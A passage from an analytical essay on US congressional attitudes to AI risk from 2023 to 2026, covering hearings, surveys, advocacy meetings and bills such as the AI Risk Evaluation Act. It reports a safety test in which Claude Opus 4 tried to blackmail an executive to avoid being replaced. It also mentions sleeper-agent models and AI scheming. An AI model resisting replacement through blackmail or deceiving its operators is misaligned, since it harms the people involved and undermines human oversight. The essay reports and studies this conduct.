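House leaders set up their own task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte and Lieu co-chaired it. Its report, published on December 17, ran to more than 250 pages and contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects from farming to copyright.

The report recommended proceeding in small steps and leaving regulation mostly to the agencies that already oversaw each industry, which was close to IBM's position in 2023. It found little evidence to justify restricting models that anyone can download, and it did not propose licenses or compulsory testing for frontier models. The need to satisfy 24 members may explain some of this caution, since several of them were more worried than the report suggests. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force who was studying machine learning at George Mason University, had said that even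 a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore (quoted in Wasil and Durgin).

Lieu told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were still gathering information about dangers such as AI instructions for making weapons. But he and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, proposed a provision in the annual defense bill that would require human involvement in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

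### The letter against California's bill

California's legislature moved faster than Congress. Its Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms" such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

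On August 15, 2024, eight of California's House Democrats signed a letter asking Gov. Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, led the effort. The other signers included Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, and Anna Eshoo and Ami Bera, who sat on the House task force. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, separately opposed the bill the next day.

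The letter argued that the bill focused on hypothetical extreme risks and neglected known problems such as discrimination, disinformation and deepfakes. It also said that the bill would hold companies to safety standards scientists had not yet developed, that developers might stop releasing open models, and that national security was a federal responsibility. The objection about standards had some merit, since Amodei had told the Senate a year earlier that the science of testing was "in its infancy," but the one about federal responsibility was weaker because Congress had no comparable bill close to passage.

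Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He gave his own reasons, including that a rule based on size could miss smaller but dangerous models, so the letter's influence on him is uncertain. The letter is still good evidence of the signers' views, because they put detailed objections to a specific text in writing and had no party interest in attacking a bill by Democrats in their own state.

### What became law

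Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. The number of AI laws did not rise in the same way. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 over nearly all of the period from 2016 to 2024.

Most of those laws concerned how the government should study, buy or use AI. A 2018 defense bill created a commission on AI and national security. A December 2020 law paid for research on detecting deepfakes, and another from the same month set up a center to help agencies adopt AI. A 2022 law required training for officials who buy AI systems. None of them required a private company to test a frontier model or report the results.

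In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their largest training projects and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He could do so without a vote because Congress had not written the requirement into statute.

Congress did adopt a version of the provision on nuclear weapons. The defense bill that Biden signed in December 2024 made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy applied to the armed forces and placed no duty on AI companies.

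## 2023 to 2026: what members and staff say about AI in private

Several people who have met members of Congress or their aides since 2023 say they heard more fear of AI in private than Congress expresses in public. Most are advocates who had come to argue that Congress should restrict advanced AI. Outsiders know only what participants chose to repeat, as with Schumer's closed forums in 2023. Journalists and pollsters have less of a stake in the answer, but they have seldom asked lawmakers or aides in confidence about extinction or loss of control.

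### Meetings with staff

The most detailed account is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue by Orpheus and hath. Orpheus is the pseudonym of Akash Wasil, who in 2023 worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement on extinction risk that Sam Altman signed. Wasil describes 50 to 70 meetings with congressional aides in May and June of that year, which he got by emailing aides who handled technology policy. Most of those he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank low in a member's office, and a few were legislative directors, who rank near the top. Aides introduced him to two members of Congress.

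Many aides found it plausible that AI could threaten global security, though Wasil had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some said they already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The most common attitude was that AI was important but that they had not had time to learn about it. Aides asked him what a large language model was, how many companies built the most advanced ones, and how to regulate them without losing to China. In about one office in ten, an aide told him that the member was very interested and might introduce a bill or help with someone else's.

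Much of the concern Wasil heard led to nothing. Aides were often glad that someone was working on extinction risk, but they did not plan to work on it themselves or expect their boss to. He counted about four aides who cared a lot about the risk and were in a good position to help pass a law. He warns that aides are "supposed to be kind to people" and would not have told him he was wasting their time, so he gave more weight to what they did afterwards. A minority sent him drafts or introduced him to colleagues.

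Wasil's account is good evidence that junior aides were willing to listen in 2023, but it is little evidence about their bosses. It is also unclear what the aides were agreeing with, because he usually mentioned superintelligence and loss of control only as part of a longer list of dangers. An aide who agreed may have been thinking of a different danger.

Other visitors have also had trouble judging such meetings. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* is an interview with Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, about their work on a model bill. They had met more than 50 aides by then. An activist who lobbied congressional offices with PauseAI, a group that wants a treaty to halt frontier AI, found the meetings encouraging but hard to evaluate, according to a summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

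One advocate, who posts as Mass_Driver, found more ignorance than fear. García Martínez quotes the advocate's examples in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. In December 2024, at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025, a representative did not know that people cannot simply look inside a language model and read how it works. Two months later, the director of a member's district office asked for material explaining what a data center is. Members cannot hide a fear of a danger they have never heard of, so these examples count against the idea that many members of Congress were secretly worried in early 2025.

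### Dinners with elected officials

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has talked with elected officials since mid-2023, increasingly often. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with one of them. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds about AI, but the boldest thing they said was that future systems might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were "much bigger than that." He feared that recursive self-improvement would lead to a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and he thought the process could start in as little as three years.

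Soares tells the story again in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online material for a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. This time the guests bring up terrorists who use AI, and Soares calls the man "a sitting elected official." He doesn't name the official or place him in Congress in either version, so the man could have held a state office. Soares says he is not free to share all the details. Both versions come from him, so the second does not corroborate the first.

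If Soares is right that the guests at that dinner feared much worse than an Iranian bomb, they were also hiding their concerns. Wasil similarly played down superintelligence in his meetings, and says he would emphasize it more if he did them again. Politicians who hear only about terrorists and foreign weapons programs may conclude that serious people do not worry about superintelligence.

Soares also cites the responses he and Yudkowsky got when they sought endorsements for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, before its publication in September 2025. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but as of the middle of that year none of them would endorse it publicly. Soares does not say how many praised it or what they liked about it.

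National security professionals were much more willing to endorse the book. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven, and five gave strong praise. A sixth, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but wrote that this might be his own failure of imagination. Several endorsers had left government and would never face voters, which suggests that politics helped keep the members silent. But an endorsement would also have tied a member to the book's title and every proposal in it, so a member who admired the book and shared some of its fears could still have declined.

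### Counting briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, publishes much larger numbers, which readers can easily mistake for numbers about Congress. García Martínez, who works there, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all to British lawmakers or their staff. García Martínez's earlier post on 70 lawmakers also described British briefings.

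The American figures are smaller and vaguer. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025, without separating the two groups. In March 2026, its founder, Andrea Miotti, reported briefings for more than 90 congressional offices, which he listed separately from the 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries. Ninety offices would be about a sixth of Congress, but a briefing for an office may have reached only one aide. ControlAI does not say how many of the Americans it briefed agreed with it.

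The British campaign is still useful evidence about politicians in general, because ControlAI asked for public commitments. Its campaign statement said that experts and company leaders considered preventing extinction from AI a global priority, and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. When García Martínez first showed the statement to aides and members of Parliament, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction." More than 100 British lawmakers have since signed, so people who work in a legislature can misjudge what their colleagues are willing to say.

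Signing the statement was probably easier for British lawmakers than it would be for members of Congress. About a third of the people García Martínez briefed were members of the House of Lords, who are not elected. The signers were also asking their government to keep a promise it had already made, whereas ControlAI wants American lawmakers to support a global ban.

### What reporters heard

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, who spoke anonymously. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

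This lawmaker was calmer in private than the party was in public. Within days, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries of New York said lawmakers needed to "act urgently," according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. One anonymous Democrat cannot represent the rest, but the remark is at least as informative as Soares's dinner, because the lawmaker was definitely in Congress and was talking to a reporter rather than to an advocate who might have welcomed a different answer.

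The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would be "a waste" for the lawmaker's own aides to spend time learning about AI. Solender also reports that Ted Lieu had privately proposed one to Democratic leaders, and that some members privately disliked the idea because it might take power from existing committees. Members' private conversations about AI evidently often concern jurisdiction and workload, as they would on any other subject.

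That September Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Senators who attend a classified briefing cannot lawfully disclose the classified information they hear, even if it changes their minds. Bernie Sanders also invited lawmakers to a private briefing on AI's dangers, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

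### Surveys of aides and officials

Anonymous surveys avoid some of the problems with anecdotes, because the aides who answer them aren't trying to please a visitor. Punchbowl News regularly surveys senior congressional aides, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, in roughly equal numbers from each party. Eighty-five aides answered the survey for *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025). Punchbowl has asked several times which bills Congress is likely to pass, including in a *Canvass Capitol Hill* survey from around early 2024 and in the April 2026 edition.

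| Survey | What aides considered likely | All | Democratic offices | Republican offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around early 2024 | AI regulation that year | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| November 2025 | Preemption of state AI rules in 2026 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| April 2026 | A federal AI framework in the current Congress | 11% | 5% | 18% |

The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the aides clearly never expected Congress to do much about AI. They were more hopeful about protections for children online, which 43 percent considered likely in April 2026. These answers are forecasts and don't measure how worried the aides are about AI.

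CNCT Capitol Pulse, which polls congressional aides, found that 86 percent of respondents thought regulating AI was primarily the government's job, including 77 percent of Republican aides (HillFaith, *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*). In another of its polls, 57 percent wanted a mix of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties (HillFaith, *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*; Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, February 3, 2026). President Trump was pressing Congress to override state AI laws at the time, so most of the Republican aides who responded disagreed with their party's president. This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys of a gap between private and public positions, but it concerns aides rather than members, and the question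 was about who should regulate AI, not how dangerous it is.

Punchbowl used a better method on another subject in April 2025, when it asked aides whether the member they worked for supported Trump's new tariffs. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) reports that 42 percent of Republican aides said their own member was opposed. Only three Republican senators voted that month to end the tariffs. Many Republicans were therefore probably hiding their opinion, and an anonymous survey could detect it. Aides' answers to a similar question about whether their boss fears losing control of AI would be much stronger evidence than any account of a dinner.

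The people closest to Congress who have answered such a question are national security practitioners. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a confidential survey of 111 of them, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran between April and July 2026. Most had worked in government, including a few in Congress. Of the respondents, 87 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Among those who gave both their estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they found acceptable, 61 percent put the risk at or above that level.

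The survey's respondents expressed more worry than most members of Congress ever have, but they still named misuse of AI by adversaries as the top threat to national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, and more than nine in ten respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample may lean toward people who take AI's dangers seriously. The results suggest that worry about losing control of AI is common among the kind of experts who brief members, but not that members share it.

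An older survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covered elected officials, but only at the county, city and township level. It questioned 524 of them in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but differed more about policy. If the same is true of Congress, a Republican's opposition to an AI bill is weak evidence of how worried they are about AI.

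### Why a worried member might keep quiet

A member who warns that software could exterminate humanity risks looking foolish, and members need their colleagues to take them seriously on every other subject. The British aides who objected to the word "extinction" were thinking of this risk. Members may be thinking of it too when they hear a colleague say, as the anonymous Democrat did, that people who make extreme predictions lose credibility.

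Republicans also have to consider their party's position. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that emergency regulation would hand the AI race to China. A Republican who calls for urgent action contradicts both men, as Anna Paulina Luna of Florida did that month when she asked for a special session. Members of both parties also have reason to be cautious because of campaign spending. AI companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 elections, according to García Martínez. Even members who take no donations from the industry can worry that their opponents will.

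Members may also not know that their colleagues agree with them. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people in a group privately hold a view but each believes the others reject it, because nobody mentions it. Telling members what their colleagues think could be enough to end it, which is not true of the other explanations. The failed prediction about the British statement fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have asked members of Congress what they think their colleagues believe.

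Many members probably stay silent on AI because they have not given it much attention. Aides told Wasil they had a hundred other priorities, and most offices did not want to lead on AI. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a review of public statements, found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members of Congress as of January 2026. Some of them may have been hiding a fear, but it is more likely that most had not formed a view.

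### An illustration with ten members

The same private beliefs can produce very different public records. Suppose ten members of Congress all fear superintelligence, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. The first will speak even if no one else has, the second once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine.

The first member gives a speech, which is enough to get the second to speak. The second member's speech is enough to get the third to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken.

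Now suppose the second member is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues to speak instead of one. The first member still speaks, but the second and third are now both waiting for two speakers, so neither of them speaks, and neither does anyone after them. The average number of colleagues a member waits for has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the number of public speakers has fallen from ten to one. A reporter who counted speeches would conclude that only one member was worried, although all ten are.

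If the cautious member is the sixth, who waits for six colleagues to speak instead of five, the chain stops after five speeches. The result depends on where the gap falls as well as on how cautious the members are. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same kind of reasoning in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a similar crowd does not.

ControlAI's campaign in Britain followed a roughly similar path. García Martínez writes that the first supporters were the hardest to win. The number of supporters grew steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50, then faster as supporters introduced colleagues and members saw people they trusted taking part. More constituents were writing to Parliament by then, and AI was improving, which also contributed to the growth.

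The example also has a weakness as an argument about Congress, because a sudden wave of speeches about AI would not by itself show that members had been hiding their fear. Once enough members are talking about AI, colleagues who are not worried might join in because silence starts to look negligent.

### How much hidden concern is there?

The simplest rival explanation is that politicians tell visitors what they want to hear, an objection Soares acknowledges people have raised to his stories. The official at the dinner went well beyond what the other guests had said, which is hard to explain as agreeing with them. But he may have known who Soares was, and Soares's views are well known. A member risks nothing by praising a book in private, so the praise is weak evidence that the member was persuaded. Aides take a small risk when they share an unpublished draft, so the fact that a minority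 did this for Wasil is better evidence than all the friendly conversations.

Aides who agree to meetings may also be unusually worried about AI. Wasil met only those who answered his emails, and aides who thought the subject was nonsense had little reason to reply. His description suggests that he attracted the curious more than the frightened, since so many wanted the basics explained. Either way, the offices he did not visit may have felt differently.

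The people telling these stories also benefit from them. Miotti seeks donors in his post, and Soares wrote his essay partly to get readers to preorder his book. Both want other advocates to speak to lawmakers as bluntly as they do, and stories of receptive officials support that advice. Wasil is more believable on this point because he reports disappointments, such as how few aides planned to act on their concern.

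Members' public remarks also make it harder to argue that they are hiding their fears. At the House roundtable in April 2026 where Eli Crane asked about "our own destruction," Dave Min, a California Democrat, said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with AI's effects. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire," the Associated Press reported. Both men spoke in front of reporters. By September, Solender had counted dozens of members calling for urgent action.

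Coxon's warning may have made those members feel free to say what they already believed. Sam Silverman, a technology policy adviser quoted by the Hindustan Times, thought instead that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. He may be mostly right, because although researchers had testified in 2023, only five senators attended the hearing with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. An election eight weeks away may also have influenced what members said.

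These accounts make it likely that some aides and a few elected officials have feared superintelligence more than they said publicly, especially before 2026. They are far too little evidence to support the claim that most of Congress secretly agrees with Soares. Some members are instead hiding doubts about the danger, as the anonymous Democrat who dismissed Coxon was.

### Alarm without a bill

A member can also sound alarmed in public and then oppose every bill that would address the risk. This is hard to prove about a particular member because Congress has held so few votes on safety rules for frontier models, and a member who quietly wants a bill to die does not have to do anything if it never comes to a vote. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to throttle their models. Like the FRONTIER Act, it had not come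 to a vote in committee by August 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026).

The charge does not fit Ted Cruz well. He has long favored light regulation, and he called AI "scary stuff" on television in September 2026, but at the time he was hoping to make progress on a bill that Amy Klobuchar was writing about catastrophic risks.

In 2024 Ro Khanna signed the letter against California's safety bill, which included a shutdown requirement. In 2026 he called for a federal AI agency and endorsed kill switches. He may have changed his mind as the technology improved, but the two positions are compatible, because the letter also argued that some of these questions belonged to the federal government.

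Members who are sincerely worried about AI can reject every available bill for opposite reasons. Some may think testing and reporting rules would only slow American companies while China caught up, while others may think the same rules are far too weak. ControlAI, for example, tells lawmakers it does not support policies that leave the danger of extinction from superintelligence in place. As of September 2026, many members calling for action had not named a bill they would vote for.

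## 2025: members speak publicly about superintelligence

By mid-2025, a few members of Congress were saying in public the kind of thing that advocates reported hearing in private. The fullest example is a hearing on June 25, 2025, before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee can investigate but cannot approve bills. The hearing was about how to stay ahead of China in AI, and the committee's chair, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, told members that the country was in "a new Cold War." But the official transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that the discussion kept returning to the danger that nobody might be able to control the most advanced systems.

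### Beall's two races

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was a contest with China for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, which he called an old game with new pieces. The second was the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time." He said people might lose control of such a system, and that in the wrong hands it could destroy electric grids or design incurable viruses.

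A policy can help in one of these races and hurt in the other. Looser rules might help American companies outsell Chinese ones, but if no one can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing. Beall wanted deregulation and faster AI adoption. He also wanted a classified government program to test models for loss of control and for use as weapons, and a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

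He did not fully explain how companies could speed up in the first race without also speeding up in the second, since the same laboratories are in both. He partly answered this when he told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that only the gap between the two countries matters. The United States could keep its lead by slowing China down, for example with tighter chip controls, and use some of that lead to be careful.

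Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. He described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. Clark said that every major laboratory's models behaved similarly when tested, but that the test scenario was extreme and no one had seen such behavior in real use.

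### What members asked

Fourteen members spoke. Four of them, two from each party, raised the possibility of AI acting against the people in charge of it.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip that he said was from *The Matrix* and described it as humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." He said AI from either country "should not be released until we know it is safe." He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the aim but pointed out that no one knows how to ensure either. Such a law would therefore effectively ban AGI until someone found out how, though Krishnamoorthi did not present it as a ban.

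Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him as Claude had turned on the executive. Clark said no, because AI companies look for such behavior and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that researchers had built such "sleeper agents", and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for this behavior. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

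Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of its AI systems. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own," could produce an independent AGI or superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. If so, winning the AI race would not be enough to keep Americans safe. Her five minutes had run out, so she requested written answers.

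Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, asked about recursive self-improvement. As he understood it, AI systems would soon do their own research and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control." He asked how the United States could use this ability while denying it to China, and what red line China must not cross. Beall put the line at the point where any AGI-level system could build its own successors, whichever country it belonged to. Moran said he absolutely agreed, then repeated that the United States had to win the race.

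Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members." He immediately added that losing the race could cause a global crisis, that "we have got to win," and that winning would take a great deal of computing power. Advocates often quote the first remark, and Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue from that week, listed it among signs that lawmakers were taking AGI seriously, though its meaning is less clear in context. Johnson later told Clark that safety and speed seemed to be in conflict. Clark disagreed, comparing safety research to the seat belts and airbags that helped carmakers sell more cars.

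Another Democrat, Seth Moulton of Massachusetts, wanted an international agreement, modeled on the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI. He thought the United States had to win the AI race first, because it would struggle to set rules if it was behind. Ro Khanna, also a Democrat, asked whether outside experts should have to verify the safety of some high-risk systems. Clark thought it was too early to decide because government and industry had not yet agreed on the tests. He hoped they would do so within a year.

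Transformer called the level of understanding at the hearing "unthinkable just months ago," but noted that Congress was then considering a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected the following week. Mowshowitz thought most of the talk was rehearsed rhetoric about beating China. Both judgments fit the transcript. Senators had mostly passed over loss of control when Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about it in 2023, but in 2025 several House members raised the subject themselves.

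### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would create a testing program much like the one Beall had requested. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would apply to anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer's duties would begin when it takes steps to start the training run.

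Each developer would have to take part in a program at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. If the department asked, the developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data, and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that had not complied could not release the system to outsiders, either by selling access or by publishing it for free download. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

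The department would have 90 days to set up the program, which would offer classified testing to measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." Such incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming," meaning that a system deceives the people running it. Serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market also counts. Testers would have to try to break each model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expected real attackers to use. The developer would get a report on the risks the testers found.

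Under the bill, a company could release a model that had done badly on every test, provided the company had taken part in the testing and handed over what the department requested. This is a much weaker requirement than the license Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licenses, and then update this plan every year. It would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

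Some of the bill's definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500 would qualify. This breadth matters less than it would in a law that punished such behavior, because testers would mainly use the definition to decide what to look for. To count as superintelligence under the bill, as under Sanders's later proposal, an AI only has to "match or exceed" people across most tasks, but the bill also requires that it be able to work alone for long periods and potentially to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

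The threshold is a more serious weakness. Sam Altman had warned senators in 2023 that Congress would need to adjust any limit based on computing power as algorithms improved. The bill lets the secretary of energy propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Until then, companies that learned to build dangerous models with less computing power could stay outside the program. The ban on release also does not stop a company from using a model internally to do AI research, the danger Moran had asked about, although the department could still demand information about it.

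Hawley left extinction off his list of AI's harms in 2023, but his 2025 bill would require the department to assess "existential threats to humanity." He argued for the bill publicly on more conventional grounds, saying in a statement quoted by FedScoop that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labor protections "take a back seat to AI."

On the day the bill was introduced, the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, prefers light regulation. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Almost a year later, the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They argued in their letter that AI agents had since hacked public websites and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

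### Sanders's autumn campaign

Bernie Sanders came to the subject of superintelligence through his concerns about jobs and the power of billionaires. In the autumn of 2025, as ranking member of the Senate's health and labor committee, he released a report estimating that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. His Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, gave some of the estimates by occupation: 89 percent of fast-food workers, 64 percent of accountants, 47 percent of truck drivers and 40 percent of registered nurses. His staff produced these numbers with the help of ChatGPT, which estimated how much of each job AI could do. They are a rough guess about what machines might be able to do, and are little help in predicting whether employers would find automation worthwhile or whether new jobs would appear.

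Sanders also warned in the op-ed of "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could take over from humans in controlling the planet. He had discussed this in public with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, and Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. But Sanders put human control last, after ownership, work, democracy, human relationships, the environment and war. He did not yet propose a law to deal with it, but promised that recommendations would follow. When he announced his bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

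### A survey by two AI models

Hearings and bills show the views of only a few members. In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI*, a roughly $300 attempt to cover every member. Roe used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements about AI, then GPT-4o to score each member from 0 to 100 on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a race with China. Roe plotted the scores against ratings of how liberal or conservative each member was.

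About 20 members took AGI seriously. Roe named 21, of whom ten are Democrats, ten are Republicans and one is Sanders. The plot showed no obvious difference between the parties. Roe excluded 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, from the plots because they had no substantial quotations.

Worry about human extinction was less evenly spread, and most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. In short descriptions of the 21, Roe credits eight of the ten Democrats, and Sanders, with clear concern about safety, but only two of the ten Republicans, Hawley and Moran. Roe describes five of the other Republicans as worried only about losing to China. Roe found this party split troubling because an issue associated with one party becomes harder to debate.

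The scoring has several weaknesses. Roe explained in reply to a reader that the method averages the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighted by how likely it was to give each one. If it was 70 percent likely to give a senator 90 and 30 percent likely to give 30, the senator's score would be 72. Another senator could get 72 because nearly all the probability was on scores close to that, so the score doesn't distinguish moderate concern from a confusing record. The scale for China also described only 0, 50 and 100, so GPT-4o had to infer what the numbers in between meant. Roe acknowledged that the scores were noisy.

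The list of 21 is also uneven. It includes Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, though someone who thought AGI was impossible could say the same. It includes Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, for interviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2023. It leaves out Dunn, who had asked about blackmail and sleeper agents, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who had talked at the same hearing about a race to superintelligence. Roe checked the published quotations and found few errors, so the larger problem is probably what the search missed or how the models assessed what it found.

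Roe also suspected that moderates worried less about extinction than members at either end of the spectrum, but called the evidence weak. A reader suggested that the pattern could be an illusion, because Congress has few moderates and few members with high scores. A plot would therefore show almost no worried moderates even if they worried as often as everyone else. The survey's finding about China is better supported, since most members who discussed AI mentioned competition with China, and the most conservative members were the most likely to discuss only that.

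By late 2026 the numbers were much higher. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Claude graded the members first, and Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade but was less thorough with the House.

The two counts are not directly comparable because Amram graded statements about catastrophe and included posts from the social network X, while Roe's list of 21 was about AGI. But these differences in method don't fully explain the difference between about 20 members and 162, particularly since dozens of members spoke out for the first time in September 2026. Amram gave one of the top grades to Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat missing from Roe's list, who wrote that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today."

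### Four attitudes to the danger

Members who call AI dangerous may have quite different things in mind, and the laws they want differ accordingly.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, fears losing control of AI. In a remark that Roe collected, he said he had become much more worried over five years because AI development resembled evolution, and many evolved strategies "are deceptive." The analogy is loose, since AI developers choose what to reward and no one does so in evolution. But the blackmail tests suggest that training can produce similar behavior without anyone intending it. This fear leads to support for testing and limits that apply to American companies as much as to Chinese ones.

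Torres worried that another country would reach superintelligence before the United States. He told the June hearing that the first country to get there would "likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century," and he wanted the government to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He spent much of his time on electricity and said China was adding generating capacity about eight times as fast as the United States. He did not ask whether the winner could control what it had built. Some members who want to race have doubts about the technology itself. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that humankind might have been better off without AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag."

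The two fears can support the same law. At the June hearing, Beall and Clark both defended strict controls on selling advanced chips to China, which appeal to members who want the US to win and to those who want fewer countries building dangerous systems. But the two fears lead to different positions on rules that would slow American companies down.

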